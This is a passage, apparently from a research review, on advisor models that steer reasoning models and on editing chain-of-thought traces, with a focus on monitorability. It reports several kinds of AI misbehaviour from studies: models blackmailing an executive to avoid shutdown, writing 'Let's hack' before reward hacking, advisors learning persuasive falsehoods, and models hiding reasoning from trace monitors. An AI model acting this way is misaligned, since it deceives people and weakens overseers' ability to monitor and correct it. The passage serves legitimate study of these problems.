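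More consultation evidently helps on the kinds of work where the reasoner was asking for too little advice, but a general instruction can't single out that work. The strict rule, for example, applied even to one-line edits. The results also come from a company's internal tests of its own product, and most of the figures have no margin of error.

### Learning when to consult

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, took the decision away from the reasoner. Their system, ARIA, is a small controller that watches an agent work and decides at certain points whether to call the advisor. The points are before each new instruction to the agent, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its result. The controller contains no language model. It reduces the situation to three facts:

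- the stage of the task, with four values: the first decision point, the next two, any later one, and delivery
- the latest output, with three values: none yet, output without an error, and output with an error
- whether the agent has already received advice, yes or no

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible states. For each state, the controller learns whether consulting is worth the cost, using the return

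G = Y − λ (c / Δ) N

Here Y is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of consultations. The average cost of one consultation is c, and Δ is the average cost per task of consulting at every opportunity. The developer sets λ, the weight given to the cost of advice. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in software projects, c was $0.049, Δ was $0.166 and λ was 0.10, so each consultation reduced the return by about 0.029. A consultation was therefore worth making if it raised the chance of solving the task by more than roughly 3 percentage points.

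The controller learned over about 150 practice runs, while both language models stayed unchanged. In each state, it chose partly at random whether to consult the advisor, and it recorded the average return that followed each choice. After training, it always took the choice with the higher average, up to a limit of four consultations per task.

The reasoner was a fast Gemini model and the advisor a stronger one. The table shows their results on 50 test tasks, averaged over three runs. The cost is for one run through all 50.

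| When the reasoner received advice | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| When the model coordinating the agent chose to ask | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| At random | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| At every opportunity | Up to 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| At fixed moments, based on Anthropic's recommendations | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| When ARIA decided | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
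| The advisor did the whole task | None | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA closed 68% of the gap between the two models at less than half the cost of using the stronger one throughout. In the most useful comparison, ARIA solved 20 percentage points more than random timing did with a similar amount of advice. The coordinating model again requested advice too rarely, and made most of its requests in the last third of the task.

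The controller's random choices during training also made it possible to estimate the effect of advice separately from the reasons for seeking it. When the agent was about to deliver, had no visible error and had not yet received advice, consulting raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, so a final check seems valuable when the agent sees nothing wrong. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 85 points, which makes the effect clearly positive but its size very uncertain.

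The best timing depended on the work. On SWE-bench, 53.5% of ARIA's consultations came just before delivery. In a customer-service test, 82.2% came in the later middle of the conversation, and success rose from 72.5% without advice to 93.3%. On a more varied set of computer tasks, ARIA did no better than consulting at fixed moments, and both scored 34.7%. A controller that learns from similar tasks helps less when the tasks differ widely. The experiments used only one pair of models.

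### Advice that arrives and is ignored

With ARIA's better timing, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of the remaining failures on SWE-bench, or about 44 of the 150 runs. The share was 16% with random timing and 71% when the reasoner could receive advice up to ten times.

A Gemini model classified the failures, and the researchers checked 40 by hand, agreeing on 35. They also looked at the advised runs in which the advisor, when last consulted, had judged the work off track. In every one, the reasoner received the relevant advice, made no correction and declared the task complete.

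This result is awkward for advocates of labels, who want the reasoner to be free to reject advice, because here it rejected advice that it needed. The reasoner had an opportunity to act, since the system added most of the advice to its next instruction and allowed one more round of revision before delivery if the advisor had found a problem. An advocate of own-voice insertion could argue that a thought such as "This fix doesn't handle the second case" would have been harder to ignore than a message from someone else.

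The experiment can't settle that, because it had no version with the advice written in the reasoner's own voice. It also counted ignored advice only in failed runs, so the figures leave out any run where the reasoner ignored wrong advice and solved the task. The 58% shows that ignored advice accounted for many failures, but not how often the reasoner was right to ignore it. Some researchers have tried to improve uptake by training the reasoner to act on expert help, while ARIA leaves the reasoner unchanged.

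### Training an advisor on the reasoner's results

The advisors in these systems are general models not trained for the role, but Asawa and colleagues trained theirs, in two designs. In the two-step design, the advisor reads the task and writes advice, and the reasoner then answers with the task and the advice in its prompt. In the three-step design, the reasoner makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the reasoner revises. The three-step design requires one more call to the reasoner.

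Let x be the task, z the advice and y the reasoner's final output. The advisor learns by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a higher reward. The aim is to maximise the average of

R(x, y), where z comes from the advisor given x, and y comes from the reasoner given x and z

In the three-step design, both models also receive the first attempt. For each task, the advisor writes several different pieces of advice, and the reasoner answers once with each. Training then makes the advisor more likely to give the advice that scored above the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If three of eight pieces led to a correct answer, the average would be 0.375, and training would make those three more likely and the other five less likely. The developer only needs to send prompts to the reasoner, so the method works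 with closed models.

The clearest test was the set of tax calculations, which used the three-step design. The reasoner received a person's details and the full filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with the untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained advisor. An automatic prompt optimiser reached 58.4%, which was also below the model's score alone.

The drop with the untrained advisor shows that GPT-4.1 mini did not weigh the advice well enough to reject bad comments, even though it had its own first attempt to compare them with. The improvement after training came from better advice, since the reasoner was the same model throughout.

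The trained advisor also helped GPT-5.2, a stronger model that had played no part in its training, raising its accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set contained only 25 tax profiles from the easiest level, so the gain is between four and five profiles. On the Kalamang translation task, where the original advisor had helped GPT-4o mini considerably, GPT-5 had already closed most of the gap by itself, and its score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8 with advice.

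In a software task, the aim was to fix faults in fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of them in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained advisor, it took 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%, so here too the reasoner failed to prevent the damage done by untrained advice. With a trained advisor, it took 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%.

### Rewarding advice for its effect

A weakness of this kind of training is that the reward R(x, y) depends on the reasoner's output, not on whether the advice is true. Two pieces of advice that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is false.

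In the bridge example, "The steel only arrives on 3 June" might persuade the reasoner to answer B in seven cases out of ten. "The city has already announced a delay" might persuade it in nine out of ten, even if the city had announced nothing. If B is correct, training favours the second sentence. An advisor trained this way could learn to be persuasive rather than honest, and a reasoner that trusts the advisor's name would have no special protection against false claims.

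The danger depends on what the reward measures. On the tax task, it measured whether the calculation was right. False statements about tax rules would often lead to wrong calculations, so the advisor had an indirect incentive to be accurate. That incentive is weaker where the reward measures only taste.

In one published example, the advisor gave correct advice but invented a reason for it. A user, Alex, wanted 1,000-word reviews, and the reward depended only on length. After training, the advisor correctly asked for 1,000 words, but it also told the reasoner that Alex preferred detailed analysis. Nothing in the task or the reward supported that claim, though it was harmless in this case. Before training, the advisor had made a similar claim about another user, Matei, and recommended 500 to 600 words when he wanted ten. Training corrected the lengths, which affected the reward, but nothing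 in it stopped the advisor from inventing reasons.

Asawa and colleagues reply that the advice remains ordinary language, which people can read and inspect. In the software task, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with a guess at the solution. The trained advisor wrote a single instruction to search the code for the word "statistics", with the command to do it, and a reader can judge whether that is sensible.

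The researchers also point to results with other models. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on review length from 0.433 to 0.836. If the advisor had learned a private code that exploited some peculiarity of GPT-4o mini, it should have done little for another company's model. The researchers acknowledge that the advice is "especially tailored" to the model used in training, which gains the most from it. They also applied advisors trained to satisfy preferences about reviews and teaching style to mathematics problems, and the reasoner's accuracy did not fall.

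This answers only part of the objection. Reading the advice shows what the advisor claimed, and transfer between models shows that the claims affect several models similarly. A persuasive falsehood could pass both tests. Someone still has to check the claims against the facts, which is impossible if the advice is encrypted. A developer could penalise false claims in the reward, but would need a reliable way to detect them.

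The label also had a smaller role in these experiments than in the argument for using one. That argument depends on the reasoner weighing the advice it receives. In the review experiments, the advice appeared under the heading "Advisor Guidance", but the prompt instructed the reasoner to write a review that followed it. This was reasonable, since the reasoner had no information of its own about the users, but it means the review results are evidence about a reasoner that follows its advisor, not one that weighs the advice.

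### Specific and general advice

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained advisors without rewarding them for changing the answer. A strong model first describes each of a reasoner's failures on questions with known answers. The researchers then group these descriptions into a fixed list of a few overall strategies and a fixed list of directives, which are specific fixes such as joining two tables when a database question names a person.

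The reasoner then attempts every training question under every strategy. A teacher, made up of a language model and some fixed rules, uses the correct answers and all the attempts to select the advice that would have helped. A small advisor then learns to make the same selection from the question alone. Software turns the advisor's choices into prepared sentences and adds them to the reasoner's prompt as optional guidance.

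This greatly limits what the advisor can make up. It mostly chooses among sentences that people can read and test beforehand, and the only new text it can add is a detail copied from the question. But it also can't supply much of a judgement. Its advice could include a reminder to check when the materials arrive, but not the fact that the steel arrives on 3 June, unless the question gave that date.

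For small reasoners, specific advice worked much better than general advice. In a simulated online shop, a 4-billion-parameter model had to find and buy a product that matched a customer's request. It lost points mostly by failing to select options such as size and colour. Telling it to inspect all the option buttons and click every required one didn't help. Naming the button, as in "you MUST click the size button labelled 'x-large'", raised its score by 8.9 points in validation. On the test set, the full advice raised the share of perfect purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%.

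Advice raised the same small model's accuracy at writing database queries from 40.0% to 43.1%. When advice did harm, it was usually because the model had applied a directive where it didn't fit. The advisor couldn't see how the database was organised, so, like the reasoner, it had to guess which tables mattered.

General advice did help a much stronger reasoner, the financial research agent sold by Koyluoglu's company, Samaya. The agent's score on 220 expert-written questions rose from 52.9% to 56.6%. Most of the gain came from general directives, such as covering every company named in the question. In a separate validation test, the agent met 63.0% of the essential criteria with no advice, 69.3% with the teacher's complete advice, and 62.6% with that advice after Koyluoglu removed the directives.

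Koyluoglu's explanation is that a small model lacks the spare capacity to work out when a general rule applies, while a stronger model can do this itself. That is plausible, but the finance agent also used different tools and did a different kind of work, and each result comes from a single run. The customer's request already contained the names of the shop's buttons, and a simple text-matching rule could have copied them. Much of the gain in the shop therefore came from turning information the reasoner already had into an exact instruction, which required little judgement from the advisor.

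## The case for leaving the trace to the model alone

Suppose the trace in the bridge example contains, "Repairs take about ten weeks, so it will probably reopen around 19 May. So it's B." If the model wrote both sentences, the jump between them is a warning that something it left out of the trace led it to B, but if a developer's software wrote the second, the jump is no evidence about the model. Someone who reads only the trace can't tell which happened. People who oppose inserting outside text consider this a serious loss, because reading traces is one of the few ways to learn what a model intends before it acts.

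### Why overseers read traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a trace to be informative. The first, necessity, is that any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the trace. In nearly all leading models, information moves one way through the layers at each step, and a late result can return to the early layers only as text. Models that learned from human writing also tend to write the trace in language people can follow. The second reason, propensity, is that models often think out loud even when they don't need to.

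Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't grade the trace, so training puts less pressure on the trace to look good. The trace may contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

An inserted judgement damages the trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer and of what it intended. If the advisor supplies "So it's B" without reasons, the steps that led to B took place in the advisor and are missing from the reasoner's trace. If software can write in the trace, an overseer has to establish who wrote a sentence like "Let's hack" before treating it as evidence of the model's intent.

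Korbak and colleagues, however, worried mainly about rewards that depend on the trace, heavy reinforcement learning that makes it less readable, and new architectures that reason without text. They weren't writing about advisors. Inserting a sentence while a model is running doesn't train the model, so it doesn't make the model's own sentences any less honest. But if a developer later trained the model on the edited traces, it might learn to write unsupported verdicts itself.

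### How reliable traces are in 2026

The argument for protecting traces depends on how informative they are, and they have become less so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In OpenAI's tests, a second model answered questions about what Astra had done, using only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or all of these together. Access to the trace still helped considerably, but Astra's traces revealed less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they were shorter and sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length.

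In a test using one set of health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's traces contained what looked like an independent rationale, even when they were long. An outside judgement can therefore affect an answer without appearing in an unedited trace. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

OpenAI also measured how well models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote in its trace about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task required written reasoning. But fewer tasks now require written reasoning,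 and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a trace may have grown about tenfold.

Other companies report smaller changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish on the subject. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though its traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier version. These results come mostly from private tests that differ between companies, so nobody can use them to rank the models.

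The trend may not be permanent. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes one loss of monitorability to badly specified rewards and reports some progress in reducing it, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a way to train for monitorability. Traces also remain useful in practice. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, if it had been running.

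Insertion and monitoring both depend on the trace affecting the answer. If a model can write about sunlight on a desk and still answer correctly, a sentence inserted in its trace may do little to change the answer. An advisor's sentence probably has the most influence on tasks where the model needs its trace, and on those tasks the trace is still worth reading. This weakens the reply, which an advocate of insertion might make, that there is now less to protect.

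### Who can write in a trace

Many developers can't edit a trace because the leading companies don't let them. Anthropic's interface returns an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning, along with a summary or no visible text. The developer sends that copy back on later turns, and a signature lets the server check that Claude wrote it, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains. If the visible text was empty, the server ignores anything a developer writes there, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*.

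Anthropic now also checks everything that came before a block of reasoning, as its *Preserved thinking* describes. If a developer changes the earlier messages, tools or developer instructions, the server returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The rule covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models.

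This also affects labelled advice. A developer can still add an advisor's message at the end of a conversation, but adding it to an earlier message would break the match. Anthropic lists injected reminders among the practices that may need to change.

OpenAI's interface likewise hides the raw reasoning. Developers get a summary and an encrypted copy to send back, so they have no readable trace to edit (*Reasoning models*). But OpenAI asks companies that host its open-weight models to return the full trace by default (*How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*).

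Rules on prefilling the visible answer vary more. Kien Do of TrendAI Research tested several services and found that OpenAI's own interface and Amazon Bedrock rejected prefills, while Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Bedrock rejected them even for DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, so users can be sure of being able to prefill an open-weight model only if they control the software that runs it. Common programs for running models on one's own machines, such as Ollama and vLLM, accept prefills without checking them.

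Anthropic's stated reason for its restrictions is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. A user who could edit the text before an encrypted block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. OpenAI shows only summaries "for safety", according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do said that prefill would be useful but "gets around some of our policy/safety training". None of these reasons is that inserted text would mislead an overseer. The restrictions also apply only to outsiders, so a company can still write whatever it likes in its own models' traces.

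### Choosing among the model's own thoughts

Someone who wants to influence the reasoning without writing any of it can use resampling. The software stops the reasoner after a partial trace r and draws several possible next sentences from the model itself:

s₁, s₂, … sₙ, each drawn from M( · | q, r)

The software keeps a sentence with the wanted property and lets the model continue from there. In the bridge example, an advisor that favoured B could steer the reasoning without writing any of it, by having the software keep "But repairs like this often overrun" and discard the sentences that accepted the ten-week estimate.

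Resampling can select only what the reasoner might have written anyway. If the question doesn't mention the steel, the reasoner is unlikely to write that the steel arrives on 3 June. A filter that looked for a delivery date might select one the reasoner had invented. Resampling can therefore convey an advisor's preference between lines of thought, but it conveys facts poorly.

It can also be expensive. If each draw has a probability p of producing a suitable sentence, the chance of finding at least one in n draws is

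1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, ten draws succeed about 18% of the time and a hundred draws about 87%.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested resampling in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or act as a whistleblower. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. To add a sentence expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern by resampling, the researchers drew a batch of sentences from the model at the chosen point in its trace and used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning to find suitable ones. For comparison, they inserted sentences they had written themselves, sentences from other models' traces, and sentences the same model had written in a different context.

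The inserted sentences had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed or reported someone. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also checked whether each sentence changed the model's plan in the text immediately around it.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
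|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. For blackmail, sentences the researchers wrote changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones did, so most of the difference in the final behaviour must have come later. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that the model often overwrites text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

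Resampling worked better because it found sentences that suited that point in the trace. The model would have continued in the same way if a person had happened to write exactly the same sentence, so the result isn't evidence that a model recognises its own words. The experiment didn't test an advisor that reads the reasoner's trace and writes a sentence to fit it, because the sentences from other models came from traces those models had written for themselves.

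Resampling doesn't fully preserve the trace as evidence either. Suppose the model expresses doubt in one draw out of fifty, and the software keeps that one. The model wrote every sentence, but an overseer would think it was hesitant when it is usually confident. Because the trace would contain no text from outside the model, the overseer would need a record of the discarded draws to detect the selection. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying models afterwards than to monitoring them live, because it takes so much compute.

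### Why two studies of resampling disagree

In the trace-editing experiments described earlier, from the post *Thought editing*, resampling failed in all five settings and randomly placed insertions usually worked best. The apparent conflict with *Thought Branches* may arise because the two studies use "resampling" for different procedures.

| | *Thought Branches* | *Thought editing* |
|---|---|---|
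| Settings | Blackmail and whistleblowing | Blackmail, reward hacking and three others |
| Models | Four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 | Three models, including DeepSeek R1 |
| What resampling keeps | A sentence with the wanted meaning | Any passage without a listed phrase |
| Where it resamples | Mainly at the five most influential sentences | Wherever a listed phrase appears |
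| What insertion adds | A sentence at a selected position | Prepared sentences, repeated at random positions |
| More effective method | Resampling | Insertion |

Both studies included a blackmail scenario and a version of DeepSeek R1, so the choice of task or model is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The selection rule is a more likely explanation. Keeping a sentence that expresses doubt gives the model a new consideration, whereas a model whose passage is rejected for containing "leverage" only has to find another word. In *Thought editing*, most phrases disappeared after one or two attempts, but the model continued towards the same behaviour.

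Another experiment by Macar and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed a sentence from a trace and kept resampling until its meaning no longer came back later in the trace. Statements about self-preservation disappeared within about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the chance of blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect. Removing a thought can evidently change what a model does, but only if the thought was important and the removal covers its meaning as well as its wording.

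Insertion probably succeeded in *Thought editing* partly because it was repeated. In one run, DeepSeek R1 reasoned its way back to its original decision after the first replacement sentence, then changed it after a second. *Thought Branches* inserted single sentences without this reinforcement. This explanation is less certain because the wording of the inserted sentences also differed, and neither study compared repeated insertions with repeated resampling for meaning.

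The results of both studies also may not carry over to advisors, because the studies concern what a model is inclined to do, while an advisor often judges what is true.

### Marked and unmarked text

A strict rule against outside text would be hard to apply, because such text already appears between or within passages of current models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes Claude reasoning between tool calls, with each result available to the reasoning that follows. Li, Dong and colleagues' system puts search extracts inside the trace itself. Overseers cope with this because markers show which passages the model wrote. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers the tool results as well as the trace. On this view, an advisor's judgement is no more of a problem than a search result, as long as it is marked.

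Korbak and colleagues allow for this reply. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve traces in their current form could rule out better safety measures, including some that intervene in a model's reasoning, though they are discussing measures used in training.

Marking who wrote a sentence doesn't separate out the sentence's effects. Macar and colleagues showed how far such effects can spread, using multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint influenced a small R1 model, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the opening part of that trace, and sampled 100 answers. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase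 was usually gradual. In hinted traces in general, the word "wait" appeared 30% less often.

An overseer who deleted an advisor's marked sentence would therefore still be reading reasoning that the sentence had shaped. But the hint in this experiment was in the prompt, and the model wrote the original traces itself, so keeping outside text out of the trace would not have prevented the problem. The only way to prevent it was to withhold the professor's opinion from the model entirely, and the same is true of an advisor's opinion.

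Showing the overseer who wrote a sentence is also a separate problem from showing the reasoner. If a developer inserted "So it's B" as the reasoner's own thought, a log of the insertion's exact position would answer much of the objection about monitoring, as long as the log stayed with the trace whenever someone shared the trace or trained a model on it. But the reasoner would still have no sign that the verdict came from an advisor.

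## How far an outside judgement moves the final answer

Text added to a trace can change the answer only if the answer depends on the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering traces and checking whether the answers changed. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tests, with traces of about four sentences. In one experiment, they cut each trace short after every sentence and made the model answer from what remained. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one trace, the assistant had correctly multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, although 7.2% was also on the list.

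The results depended on the task. On algebra problems, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of basic science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without it. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered and not just the extra computation. Larger models relied on reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one.

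Later work refined these tests. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that mistakes in the reasoning changed the answer much more often when the model had first split the question into smaller ones. *LIFT* (2025) used a finer measure, the drop in the log-probability of the answer a when step i and everything after it disappear:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

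This detects a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signs in four reasoning models that the first and last steps of a trace have special influence.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the reasoning happens in the trace. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that most of it happens in the model's hidden states, and points out that better accuracy with a trace doesn't prove that the trace produced the answer. However, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers inserted hints into the thinking of three reasoning models, and the hints changed the models' answers.

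These experiments don't predict which suggestions a given model will accept. That depends on what the model believed beforehand.

### A formula for the effect of advice

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for this. Let q(y) be the probability the model gives to an answer y before it receives advice, and p(y) the probability afterwards. Then

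p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp φ(y)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each possible answer by the sum over all possible answers gives each answer's probability.

The exponent 1 + a is the prior weight, which sets how much of the model's original preference between answers remains. At 1, the original odds between answers are unchanged. At 0, all answers start with equal odds, and values in between shrink the differences. The second term, φ, is the tilt, which is zero for every answer except the one the advisor proposes. Its size depends on who seems to have sent the advice, how they worded it, how well the model can solve the problem alone, and how much any check of the proposed answer influences the model. A tilt of 2 multiplies the odds of the proposed answer by e², or about 7.4.

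A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule has a = 0. The rule multiplies the original odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the advice if the proposed answer is right divided by its probability if the other answer is right. The original odds count once, at full weight, because advice doesn't invalidate what the reasoner already knew. A prior weight above 1 overcounts the earlier opinion, and a weight below 1 undercounts it.

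In the earlier bridge calculation, which was the Bayesian case, an advisor that is right 80% of the time raised B from 30% to 63%. With a prior weight of 0.4, the same advice would raise B to 74%. At that weight, an advisor that is right only 60% of the time would raise B to 52%, so the reasoner would switch to B when it should have stayed with A.

### A worked example

Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The probabilities here are invented. Before any advice, a model gives 127 a probability of 0.80, 137 a probability of 0.10 and 138 a probability of 0.01. Advice then arrives with a tilt of 2. With a prior weight of 0.4, the odds of the proposed answer against 127 are

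advice of 137: (0.10 / 0.80)^0.4 × e² ≈ 0.435 × 7.39 ≈ 3.2

advice of 138: (0.01 / 0.80)^0.4 × e² ≈ 0.173 × 7.39 ≈ 1.3

| Advice | Odds against 127 before advice | After advice, prior weight 1 | After advice, prior weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.125 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 138 | 0.0125 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

With full prior weight, the model narrowly keeps the right answer, 127, when the advice is 137 and easily keeps it when the advice is 138. With a prior weight of 0.4, it gives up 127 in both cases. The more plausible mistake, 137, is still more persuasive, but lowering the weight multiplies its odds by only about 3.5, compared with about 14 for 138.

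The example gives both suggestions the same weight, which a careful model wouldn't do. The answer must end in 7, because 4 × 8 + 5 = 37, so checking the last digit rules out 138 but not 137.

### The measured prior weights

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, in eight domains including arithmetic, logic puzzles and genetics. They measured the probability of each candidate answer before showing the model any advice. They then gave the advice either in the user's message, as in "For reference, my calculator showed 137", or as the result of a tool call.

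All nine models that took the arithmetic tests gave up part of their original opinion when they received a suggestion. Their prior weights, which measure how much of that opinion they kept, were between 0.20 and 0.65. They gave up more when the suggestion came from a tool (weights of 0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, had the weight of 0.00, meaning it kept nothing of its original preference once a tool had reported a number.

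Adoption of wrong answers fell by a median of about 18 percentage points when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" instead of "my calculator showed". Changing the name of the tool made little difference. A label therefore both adds to the tilt and lowers the prior weight in the formula. The model receives only the label's text, so anyone who can write "my calculator showed" gets the extra influence. Kawada and Kellis recommend verifying the source of a message outside the text.

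The formula is an approximation because advice also raised the probability of answers near the proposed one, which itself received only 31% to 60% of the total tilt. The formula therefore predicts whether a model adopts a suggestion better than it predicts what the model answers when it rejects the suggestion.

A more important limit is that the advice in these experiments came from users and tools in the conversation. The researchers didn't insert any of it into a reasoning trace. They also turned thinking off and, in the arithmetic tests, told the models to reply with only the answer. The weights therefore apply to models that had to respond to advice immediately, and a reasoning model that continues for several paragraphs after an insertion may behave differently.

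### Advice to models that think first

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, let the models think before answering and found prior weights close to 1. They tested three open-weight models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions with four options. After the options, they added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or attributed the same opinion to a friend or a dog. They sampled 200 to 500 complete answers for each version of each question. When a model had originally given the suggested answer a probability between 10% and 90%, the fitted prior weight was between 0.9 and 1.1. The odds between the other options barely changed, as the formula requires.

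The models kept their original opinions but gave the advice too much credit. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion produced an average tilt of at least 2, enough to raise an answer from 10% to about 45%. Guo and colleagues also told these two models how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the Bayesian tilt is

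φ = log( 3r / (1 − r) )

The tilt should be zero when r is 25%, the rate of a random guess, and negative below that. Yet both models moved towards the suggested answer even when told that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the tilt, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still left an average tilt of about 0.44. The models could process negative statements, since they moved away from an option when a professor ruled it out.

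This is a problem for labelled advice, because the label helps only if the reasoner uses its information about the advisor. Larger models can do much better. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, stated how reliable the reports were, and calculated the exact Bayesian answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly that answer when the reports were independent. The main remaining obstacle for such models may be that developers seldom know how often an advisor is right about a particular kind of question.

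Thinking may also explain why Guo and colleagues found higher prior weights than Kawada and Kellis. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested seven models on which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. Their answers depended mostly on the last few letters when they answered without thinking, but almost equally on every position when they thought first. A model that answers without thinking may similarly give too much weight to the latest message. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies of advice also used different models, questions and ways of measuring probability.

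### The reasoner's own typical mistake

According to Kawada and Kellis, the most dangerous wrong advice repeats a mistake the reasoner already tends to make. To find these mistakes, they had each model answer every arithmetic problem 48 times and took its most common wrong answer from one half of the samples. They compared that answer with two to four wrong answers that the model hadn't produced, but that were about as far from the correct answer and had the same relation to its last digit.

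All nine models accepted their own typical mistake more often than the comparison answers. Gemma-4-31B, which resisted wrong advice best on average, accepted the comparison answers 6.4% of the time and its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their own typical mistakes 99% of the time and the comparison answers 63% to 66% of the time. The gap was smallest in Qwen3-4B, at 6 percentage points, because that model accepted nearly everything.

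These figures partly measure mistakes the models would have made without advice. On 77% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, the typical mistake was already more probable than the right answer. A measurement inside Llama-3.1-8B shows more clearly what the advice added. The typical mistake was the model's leading answer on 48.3% of the problems before the advice and on 97.7% after it. The advice mainly raised the probability of the proposed answer, while the probability of the right answer changed much less.

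An advisor that makes the same mistakes as the reasoner is therefore a poor safeguard. Without advice, the reasoner might be wrong half the time but uncertain enough that a second attempt could reveal the mistake. Once it receives the advice, it is wrong nearly every time, and an observer sees two models agree.

### From help to harm

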